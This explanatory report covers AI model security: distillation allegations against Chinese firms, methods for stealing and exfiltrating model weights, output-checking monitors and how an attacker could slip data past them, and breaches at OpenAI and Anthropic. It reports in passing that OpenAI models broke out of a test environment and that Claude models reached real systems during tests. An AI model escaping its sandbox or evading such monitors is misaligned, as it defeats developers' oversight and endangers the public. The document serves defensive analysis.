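| Models on the agencies' list | Public release | Available before R1 came out? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
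| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't official names and probably refer to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. At least eight of the twelve models therefore can't have contributed to the original R1, and three of those came out after the period the agencies give.

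DeepSeek released several updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may simply have used "R1" and "V3" for the whole series. In that case the dates in the advisory are wrong, but if the dates are right, the list is wrong. Either way, the advisory is weak evidence about the version of R1 that drew wide attention in January 2025. DeepSeek could still have trained that version on answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which were available in time. In 2025 DeepSeek denied that it had trained R1 by copying OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many of their answers.

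Moonshot's entry raises other doubts. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt, so using it hardly counts as getting round restrictions. The agencies also say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, published two days later, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu. Moonshot might have got the data from a reseller, or the agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks.

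The agencies call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. The figure leaves out a lot, but distilled data is probably a small part of that. Under the same assumptions as before, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek by February would cost less than $4,000. A hundred times as many would cost about $375,000. The omission is large only if "true cost" means what American developers spent on the models that gave the answers.

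The general charge rests partly on what the developers themselves saw, and none of this refutes it, but the advisory isn't independent proof of each detail. Outsiders also can't easily establish that distillation is the core of these companies' work. Counting requests shows how much effort a company puts into distillation, but measuring how much distillation contributed to its models would require retraining them without the collected data.

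### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day, calling the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that AI companies use everywhere, including in the United States, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said Washington was using the issue as a pretext to protect its monopoly on computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also complained that American developers abuse their market power by writing overly broad geographic limits into their user agreements.

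The ministry has a point that distillation is common practice. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that he used its models' output to train those of his company xAI. The ministry also says that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. But the comparison is incomplete, because many Chinese developers publish their models for others to adapt, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the ministry's reply, which defends distillation but does not answer the allegations about false identities and stolen cards.

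### Whether it is theft

The most obvious wrong in copying a model this way is breach of contract. Customers accept terms of use when they open an account, and a developer can sue those who break them or cut off their service. American officials prefer to call it theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused entities mainly in China of such campaigns.

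Existing law only partly supports calling this copying theft. The US Copyright Office doesn't register text written entirely by a machine, so a developer would struggle to claim copyright in its model's answers. Trade-secret law allows people to learn how a product works by studying it, but not to obtain secrets by misrepresentation. A model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret because any paying customer can read them. Reasoning that the developer hides is more likely to be protected, particularly if someone used a false identity to extract it. Paying with stolen cards is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers, though a reseller of access may have committed it. No court is publicly known to have ruled on any of these campaigns.

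Export law may not help either. Fortune (2026) reported in June that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The controls restrict a Chinese company's chip purchases more clearly than its queries to a model.

AI developers are also in a weak position to object to others learning from their work, because they trained their models on other people's writing. Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the February accusations that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books. That case concerned pirated copies, and the judge had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Even if developers are being inconsistent, that doesn't excuse using fraudulent accounts to copy their models.

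### Government direction or commercial conduct

The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence assessments, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction, and SecureWorld points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. The government could have learned of the copying from news reports, since by September 2026 American companies had been complaining about it publicly for more than a year and a half.

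The companies have enough reason of their own to copy models. They compete with each other as well as with American developers, have fewer advanced chips, and can improve their products cheaply this way. Among other things, they allegedly asked Claude for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Chinese law requires chatbots to avoid such subjects, so a company would want these alternatives without instruction from an intelligence service.

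The relayed conversations are the best evidence against close state control. Anthropic says one of the Moonshot customers whose requests reached Claude was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. That customer uploaded surveillance data on one person, with video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. Another customer exposed working passwords from major Chinese companies. DeepSeek allegedly relayed data from a Chinese police project and from an agency linked to Russia's Defence Ministry. An intelligence service that planned the campaigns is unlikely to have chosen to send such material to an American company. It could have ordered the distillation without knowing how the companies did it, but that would mean its control was loose.

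The Chinese state can benefit from distillation without ordering it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for surveillance and military work, and that a PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system built on DeepSeek. If distillation improved those models, the military gained from it. But the military would gain from any improvement to the models, so this is little evidence of who decided to distil.

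On the public evidence, this copying is commercial conduct that the Chinese government tolerates and defends diplomatically. Beijing could probably end much of it by telling a handful of companies to stop, but to deter them, American sanctions would have to outweigh a large commercial benefit. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plans would frighten China's AI companies, and Anthropic's counts for May to July suggest he was right.

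### Countermeasures and their costs

The agencies recommend that developers watch for unusual use, alter the answers they give to suspects, and share what they learn. Signs of unusual use include accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) also lists stronger identity checks among the recommendations.

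Such signs were easier to interpret when people typed their own questions. Now an honest company that leaves AI agents working overnight also sends requests at all hours, and it may reach its limits on the first day. Distillers are rare among customers, so even an accurate detector will flag many honest ones. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 4,500 distillers' accounts and about 10,000 honest ones.

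The agencies suggest that developers quietly give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, vary the style of correct answers or the steps used to reach them, or switch the suspects to a weaker model. If told, the suspects could find a way around these measures. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would get a poorer model than they paid for and not know to complain. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, though developers can tell only those they can identify.

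Some measures against copying affect all users. They now see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, so they lose a way to check how it reached an answer. In *The Distillation Game*, student models trained on summaries improved less than those trained on full reasoning, but still improved noticeably. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) explores rewriting the reasoning so that people can still follow it but models learn less from it. Developers can also add random noise to answers, which makes the model harder to copy but less accurate for paying users.

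Strengthening one model's safeguards may mostly send distillers to other models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker safeguards. This is a good reason for developers and cloud companies to share account details and traffic patterns. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Kratsios memo promised that the government would share information too. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't say who would organise the exchange between competitors or what legal protection the companies would have. Also, if one developer wrongly flags a customer on a shared list, that customer might lose proper service from several.

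## Removing stolen data, and the monitoring that should notice

Hackers who have broken in, and employees who mean to pass on files, have to move the data onto a computer they control. Security specialists call this step exfiltration, and it may be the victim's last chance to stop the theft. Distillers don't need this step, because the developer's own servers send them the model's answers.

How hard stolen data is to remove depends mostly on its size. The roughly two thousand pages that Linwei Ding copied from Google would take up about 6 megabytes as plain text, which an ordinary home connection can send in seconds. A two-terabyte file of weights is more than 300,000 times as large. That size gave developers some protection with little effort, because a transfer of terabytes should stand out in network traffic records. Research documents never had this protection, and recent work suggests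 that weights have less of it than people assumed.

### How long a model takes to leave

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

*time = size ÷ (compression × unnoticed transfer rate)*

Compression is how many times smaller the thief can make the file. The unnoticed transfer rate is how much they can send each day without anyone reacting. For example, a thief who can send 100 gigabytes a day needs 20 days to remove a two-terabyte model. If they first make it 16 times smaller, they need 1.25 days. At the same rate, sending Ding's pages would take about five seconds.

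Each extra day gives the company another chance to notice the transfer. If it has a 5 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, the thief has a 36 per cent chance of completing the 20-day transfer and a 94 per cent chance of completing the shorter one.

A thief can instead send less data each day over a longer period. The hackers who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed in their victims' networks for an average of 393 days. Stealing a two-terabyte model over that period would mean sending only about 5 gigabytes a day, or about 320 megabytes with 16-fold compression. Outsiders don't know what rate would go unnoticed at a given developer, and the developer may not know either unless it has tested its alarms.

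### How far a model can shrink

Companies already compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they can't go much further because the smaller version still has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief can compress a model much more, because the file doesn't have to work when it is sent out. They can repair the damage afterwards with further training on their own chips. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

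Their method splits the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical ones. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. The thief only has to send the lists and a record of which entry replaces each group. The team compressed two small Chinese models that anyone can download, trained them further to repair the damage, and gave them a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

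| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Exam score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | – | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | – | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5 |

The paper's headline result is the third row, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold compression. The small model lost only 1.6 points on the exam, but the probability it gave to the correct next token in ordinary text fell by about a third on average. The larger model lost 22 points on the exam at a milder level of compression. However, it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the small one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of less repair training.

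The paper suggests that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more. Its evidence is Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights were compressed 160-fold with little error. But the team lacked the resources to run full evaluations and measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. For a leading model, which is far larger, the 16-fold figure is a plausible guess and the 160-fold figure is close to speculation. Compression also helps a thief less if the company already stores the model in a smaller format. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1.15 would shrink the file only about 3.5-fold.

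Even so, a thief could use more modest fivefold compression, which lowered the larger model's score by five points, to cut the 20 days in the example to four.

The paper also tests three defences. The first is to train the model a little more so that its weights become harder to compress. This made the compressed file 3 to 10 per cent larger, which would add at most three hours to the 1.25-day transfer.

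The second defence keeps changing the model's stored numbers without changing its answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A standard calculation undid much of this. The team put a recovered layer into a smaller model and had it working after a few dozen training steps. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

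The third is a forensic watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where that copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to add to one layer and was still fully readable after the model was trained on another 1.2 million tokens. The team prefers this defence because it is effective and takes little compute, but did not test it against deliberate removal. A thief who used the paper's compression method would also retrain the model on about 800 times as much text as the watermark test used. A watermark can only identify a copy that somebody gets to examine, so it could help against a company that releases a stolen model, but not against an intelligence service that keeps it on its own servers.

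### Limits on outgoing traffic

The developer can more directly control another term in the formula, the transfer rate. In May 2025 Anthropic announced what it called preliminary limits on the data that can leave the systems holding its weights. *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists these among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The company said it expected to lower the limits enough that even a thief who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would struggle to remove the weights before being detected.

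A limit on outgoing data is easy to set for a machine that has no reason to send much. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has trained its leading models with no live internet access and has cut off the whole cluster of machines, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But a model that serves customers sends answers all day, so its limit must be high enough for the busiest hour. If customers need one terabyte a day on average and the company allows two to cover the peaks, a thief could in principle use the spare terabyte to remove a two-terabyte model in two days without delaying any answers.

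The problem gets worse as models produce more than text. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls 200,000 customer accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of the output those accounts receive. They assume a 3.6-terabyte model, a common size estimate for GPT-4, and 32-fold compression, more than they applied to either of their test models. Under these assumptions, stealing the model would take the following times.

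| What each account receives in a day | Full model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

These are best cases for the attacker. Two hundred thousand accounts is ten times as many as the largest reseller network Anthropic has described, and with a tenth as many, every time in the table would be ten times as long. The thief's chance of success also depends heavily on the quality of the monitoring. If the chance of detection is one in a thousand each day, the thief in the first row would almost certainly fail to remove the full model but would have an 83 per cent chance of removing the compressed one. If it is one in a hundred, the 83 per cent chance falls to 15 per cent.

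Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold a language model's weights separate from those that assemble images and sound for customers. The servers with the weights would then need to send only text, and the company could hold them to the top row of the table.

### Checking the answers

A thief who has taken over a server can get around a traffic limit by hiding stolen data inside normal answers. A model often has several plausible choices for the next word, and the hacked server can choose among them in a pattern that encodes the data. The answer still reads well, and the thief receives it through their own customer account.

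*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect stolen model weights hidden in a model's answers. A model uses random numbers to help pick its words, and those numbers all follow from one starting value, the seed. If the company records the seed, a second, trusted server can repeat the request and see which words the model should have picked. In the paper's example of a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte of answers a day, this check raises the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200.

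The one-day starting point isn't realistic, because the thief would have to replace every answer with stolen data, and customers would complain within minutes. The 200-fold slowdown is more useful. A 200-day delay also makes the stolen model less valuable. At the rate of progress RAND reports, training a model as good as Gemini Ultra from scratch would by then cost about $113 million instead of nearly $200 million.

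Honest servers don't match perfectly either, because tiny rounding differences between chips sometimes tip a close choice the other way. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. An alarm triggered by the first seriously suspicious word, following Rinberg and colleagues' criteria, flagged almost all honest traffic. The newer method instead adds up weak evidence over many answers and gives more weight to mismatches where the choice wasn't close. It is designed to have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, if normal traffic stays like the traffic used to calibrate it.

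In simulations, the monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who did know the seed could change only the closest choices, the ones honest servers also get wrong. On one of the four models, such an attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm. Sending out a two-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 500 trillion tokens. Even a thief who controlled servers producing a trillion tokens a day would need about 17 months, or 33 days with 16-fold compression.

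Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or some thirty answers of the length the team tested. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say their method can slow the theft of weights but can't prevent the theft of small secrets. Keri Warr, a researcher on both papers, works at Anthropic, so at least one leading developer is taking an interest in this approach, though neither paper says any company uses it.

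### Weights in chip memory

A developer that rents chips also risks theft by the data center's operator. The measures above all monitor the developer's own network, so they may miss someone who reads the weights directly from the hardware. Chips hold the weights in memory while the model is in use, usually in a regular layout that makes a raw copy fairly easy to interpret.

Chipmakers offer a partial defense called confidential computing, which encrypts data as it moves between processors and blocks the cloud operator's software from reading it. Sources disagree on whether it also encrypts the weights in the AI chip's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) treats them as encrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, say that the chip only controls who may read them, because decrypting them at every use would make the model far too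 slow. If they are right, someone with physical access and suitable equipment could still copy the weights in readable form.

Jain and colleagues' software scrambles the layout of the weights in memory, so that a raw copy is hard to piece together, and it hardly slows the model. It doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the server's operating system, because the key to the layout is there. They describe their goal as making theft harder, not keeping the weights secret.

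The slowdown from confidential computing may matter less than it did. CloakLM puts it at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, which discourages companies from switching the protection on, but the benchmark study found that better settings remove most of the loss. Neither approach would stop a hacked server from sending the weights out through its normal network connections.

### Code that any engineer can read

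Traffic limits will not catch stolen research that fits in a file of a few kilobytes, so the company has to notice when someone reads things they have no reason to read. That is difficult if everyone is allowed to read nearly everything.

OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, according to five people familiar with its practices who spoke to Reuters, in a report The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and several came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some of the board.

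Wide access weakens monitoring as well as secrecy. Suppose 2,000 people can open the repository and each looks at 20 files a day from projects other than their own. That makes 40,000 harmless events a day, and a thief's reading would look the same. The size and complexity of the repository may once have put thieves off, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The company's engineers also use agents all day, so it has to decide what counts as an unusual search. Hacktron's researchers got into this repository after breaking into several employees' ChatGPT accounts.

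OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor all of the company's code. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive research. This is more reassuring about the weights than about research insights, because a method that OpenAI doesn't class as "most sensitive" may still be worth stealing, and only OpenAI knows which methods it classes that way.

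### Tools that change without review

Researchers build and alter their own tools, such as the sandboxes meant to isolate new models during testing. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of these tools, and that employees often changed them without anyone checking whether the change had created a vulnerability. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools' security regularly.

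This kind of hole can go unnoticed because the monitoring was designed for an earlier version of the tool. If the plan says that a sandbox has no internet connection, the security team may not be watching for data that leaves through one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related failure. In three incidents, Claude models got into real computer systems during tests because a mistake in an outside supplier's settings had left the test environment connected to the internet. Nobody stole anything, but someone could have used the same connection to send data out.

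In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment by combining previously unknown flaws with passwords that had leaked online. The company has since set AI models to search its systems for mistaken settings, excessive permissions and unintended connections, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). AI also assesses almost all security alerts before a person sees them, though people still make the high-impact decisions. This probably helps with the volume of alerts, but if the AI wrongly dismisses one, an analyst may never see it.

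Reviewing every change slows research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote of AI leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure." He may be right about the incentives, but losing a training method would do much more harm than an hour's delay for review.

### Research in chat messages

Staff also write down insights in chat systems such as Slack. OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a website for storing code. Reuters reported that a hacker who got into the company's chat system in 2023 took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company, which is not very reassuring at a company that large.

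Anthropic had a similar problem in October 2026, when Cathedral Systems, a young security company founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that its researchers had got into Anthropic's internal systems. The researchers had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then used AI agents to attack the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* adds that some of the messages discussed advanced AI models.

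Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral got into a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights, customers' messages or Claude's answers. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and kept the affected services offline until their makers had confirmed a fix.

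Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about what the break-in meant. The test was part of a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws, but Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it did, and exaggerated the consequences for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the *Washington Post*'s report, so Cathedral gains from alarming the government. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to play the matter down. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

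The factual claims made by Anthropic and Cathedral mostly fit together. Anthropic can be right that it lost no code or weights even if Cathedral read messages about a model, including things a competitor would like to know. Anthropic's statement that it noticed "some" of the activity implies that it missed the rest, and the company hasn't said how long the agents had been inside when the first alarm went off. Cathedral sent a report afterwards, which a state group would not have done.

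Network monitoring can't detect the theft of spoken information. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan recorded OpenAI meetings over three weeks before staff found a device in the conference room. Weekly searches of the room would have limited the recording to about seven days, provided they found the device.

### Campaigns that nobody sees whole

Even a company with good monitoring sees only what happens on its own systems. In the hacking campaign of September 2025, Anthropic could read the hackers' requests to Claude, while each of the roughly thirty targets could at most see someone trying to get into its own network. Anthropic told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities as it investigated, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). If the hackers had divided their work among several AI services, as distillers do with their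 traffic, no single provider would have seen as much.

Splitting the work among providers also defeats simple thresholds. Suppose each of five providers investigates any customer who sends more than 1,000 suspicious requests a day. A group that sends 800 a day to each provider sends 4,000 in total without triggering an investigation.

Monitoring can also miss misuse by contractors. In April 2026 an outsider, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, alerted the company that a few people at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models for things outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access had been open for several weeks, and that it included the restricted model Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. This may be the same episode as the Discord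 group's use of Mythos. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of being told, and nobody took weights or customer data.

After the July incident, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that "no company can do this alone" and asked AI developers, security firms and software maintainers to share their findings, fixes and working methods. Sharing these would help them all close the same vulnerabilities sooner. But companies would also have to exchange account records and server addresses to recognise one group's campaign across several services, and some of those would belong to innocent customers.

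## How well the leading developers are protected

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays the report. A company at SL3 can probably keep its model weights from criminal groups and disloyal employees. A company just below SL3 might lose them to either.

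The routine operations of leading state-sponsored groups are OC4, one level above what SL3 should stop. Nobody knows how likely one such operation is to steal the weights from a company at SL3, but if the chance were one in five, four independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND thinks a leading cyber power can run far more than four a year. The rating hardly matters against OC5 operations, because RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet build a defence that would hold against them.

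RAND's original scale covers the security of model weights, not research. In 2026, outside researchers got into OpenAI's code and Anthropic's chat messages, but neither company found that the researchers had reached any weights. The break-ins are therefore consistent with a rating near SL3 but don't confirm it.

### Who made the judgement

The *Financial Times* relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a critic who has examined both companies' defences and once worked on the White House's National Security Council, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She may have been drawing on the same assessments.

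Anthropic said that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, The Straits Times reported. RAND did not reply to Reuters, so only Anthropic has publicly identified the assessor. The assessors' level of access to OpenAI is also unclear. Assessors without access can read a company's policies, interview people and study known incidents, but they will miss controls the company keeps secret and weaknesses it hides or hasn't found, so the true level of protection could be higher or lower than the assessed level.

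Anthropic said it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers, and that defending against advanced state-backed threats needs more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. In these replies, neither company claimed to be above SL3.

### What Anthropic admits

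Anthropic's risk report, published in August 2026, is better evidence, since its staff can see the systems and had little reason to understate their strength. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, describes the main admission, which is that Anthropic built its current protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who link several unknown software flaws into one attack. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer meets the standard needed to stop those attackers.

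Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, which is the company's own standard and not RAND's SL3. Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into force. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a minor revision to a footnote, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider a state had compromised. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so this gap alone might explain a rating just below SL3.

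The August report lists ten controls that are meant to work together. A thief with a researcher's password would also need the researcher's physical security key and an approved computer. Opening the weights requires a second person's approval, the computers run only approved programs, and limits on outgoing traffic slow the copying. These are serious obstacles for a criminal, but a state group might get past them by finding a flaw in the software that enforces them or by recruiting two people. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell how many have known weaknesses.

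Anthropic expects protecting its models to get harder for three reasons. It is adding computing sites at many providers, some with weaker security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. And as developers block distillation and check customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

### Google, Mistral and the Chinese developers

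Anthropic can't see inside its competitors' systems, so its claim about them is only an informed opinion. Google is the most likely exception, because it has defended itself against state hackers the longest. After a 2009 intrusion that it traced to China, it rebuilt its internal network to check the user and device behind each request instead of trusting anyone already inside. Linwei Ding, who had legitimate access, was still able to copy files for almost a year.

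Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tied its safety framework to RAND's levels since 2025. The framework recommends that the whole field strengthen security as models become more dangerous, with the strictest levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The company said its own adoption of these recommendations might depend on whether others adopted them too. Elon Musk's xAI said in August 2025 that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker, a threshold close to Anthropic's.

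Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. For their most capable models, signatories must specify which attackers they intend their defences to stop. These must include insiders and outside non-state attackers, and each company judges which other attackers to expect.

No Chinese or European developer has a publicly known rating on RAND's scale. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so they have less to lose from weight theft, but they still have research and customer data to protect. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with chat histories and secret keys among more than a million log entries. Press reports that year said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The company may therefore have applied one of the harsher measures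 associated with SL4 while neglecting basic access control.

### What SL4 and SL5 would demand

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access. RAND's higher security levels add vetting and restrictions on researchers' lives outside work.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it costs | What a government could add |
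|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks for weights and sensitive research | Remote hacking, and sending out stolen files | Staff must pass every program, dataset and result through a checkpoint | Long experience of running classified networks |
| Vetted staff | Planted candidates and some recruitment | Slower hiring, and fewer researchers from abroad | Checks against classified records |
| Controlled suppliers | Poisoned software and tampered equipment | Fewer suppliers and older software | Warnings about suppliers that spies have compromised |
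| Limits on travel and communication | Approaches by recruiters, and careless talk | Some researchers will refuse to work this way | Warnings about particular people and events |

SL5 takes these measures furthest and needs some equipment that companies can't simply buy. RAND's 2024 report suggested special hardware that would hold the weights and let out only the model's answers, like the sealed devices banks use to hold encryption keys. It warned that some measures could take about five years to put in place, so a company that starts only when it needs SL5 may be too late.

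RAND expects companies to need government help at this level, partly because they can't lawfully collect much of the relevant information. A company can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts, for example. It also can't easily test its defenses against an OC5 operation, since most people who know how to mount one work for governments.

Anthropic has tried part of this on a small scale. Its *Previous goals* (2026) archives a plan to simulate isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security, and to measure how much work they would take. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the project by four and a half months to fix more ordinary weaknesses first. It also said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive.

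By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had built a prototype, had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems, and planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. It had not concentrated on physical security and gave no figure for the lost productivity.

Anthropic aims to complete most of its list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, but it thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability is one of the points at which Anthropic's own policy recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes its target dates for the improvements as "no hard commitments".

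### What the slowdown might be worth

No published figure is available, but a hypothetical example shows what the argument depends on. If strict security slowed a developer's research by 20 per cent, the developer would lose about 2.4 months of progress in methods over a year. If a rival stole methods worth six months of progress, the developer's lead would shrink by six months. Strict security would therefore be worth the delay if it cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 40 percentage points. If the theft would shorten the lead by a full year, the threshold would fall to 20 points.

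A company that considers only its own lead might reasonably decide that its risk isn't that high, but a hostile state could use a stolen model that finds software flaws to harm everyone else. Gupta reports that American officials have said OpenAI and Anthropic developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. If that software were stolen, most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies.

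### Emergency work and former spies

Both companies have accepted some slowdown in 2026. In April Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new features. It cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block any outgoing traffic that had not been approved. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

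OpenAI acted in August, after Hacktron's researchers and OpenAI's own escaped models had shown how exposed the company was. The Indian Express reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security. After Reuters asked about employees' earlier warnings, OpenAI announced plans for another security "sprint". Sprints are useful for fixing a backlog of known flaws, but they are a poor substitute for SL4, which requires people to keep working under restrictions after the emergency has passed.

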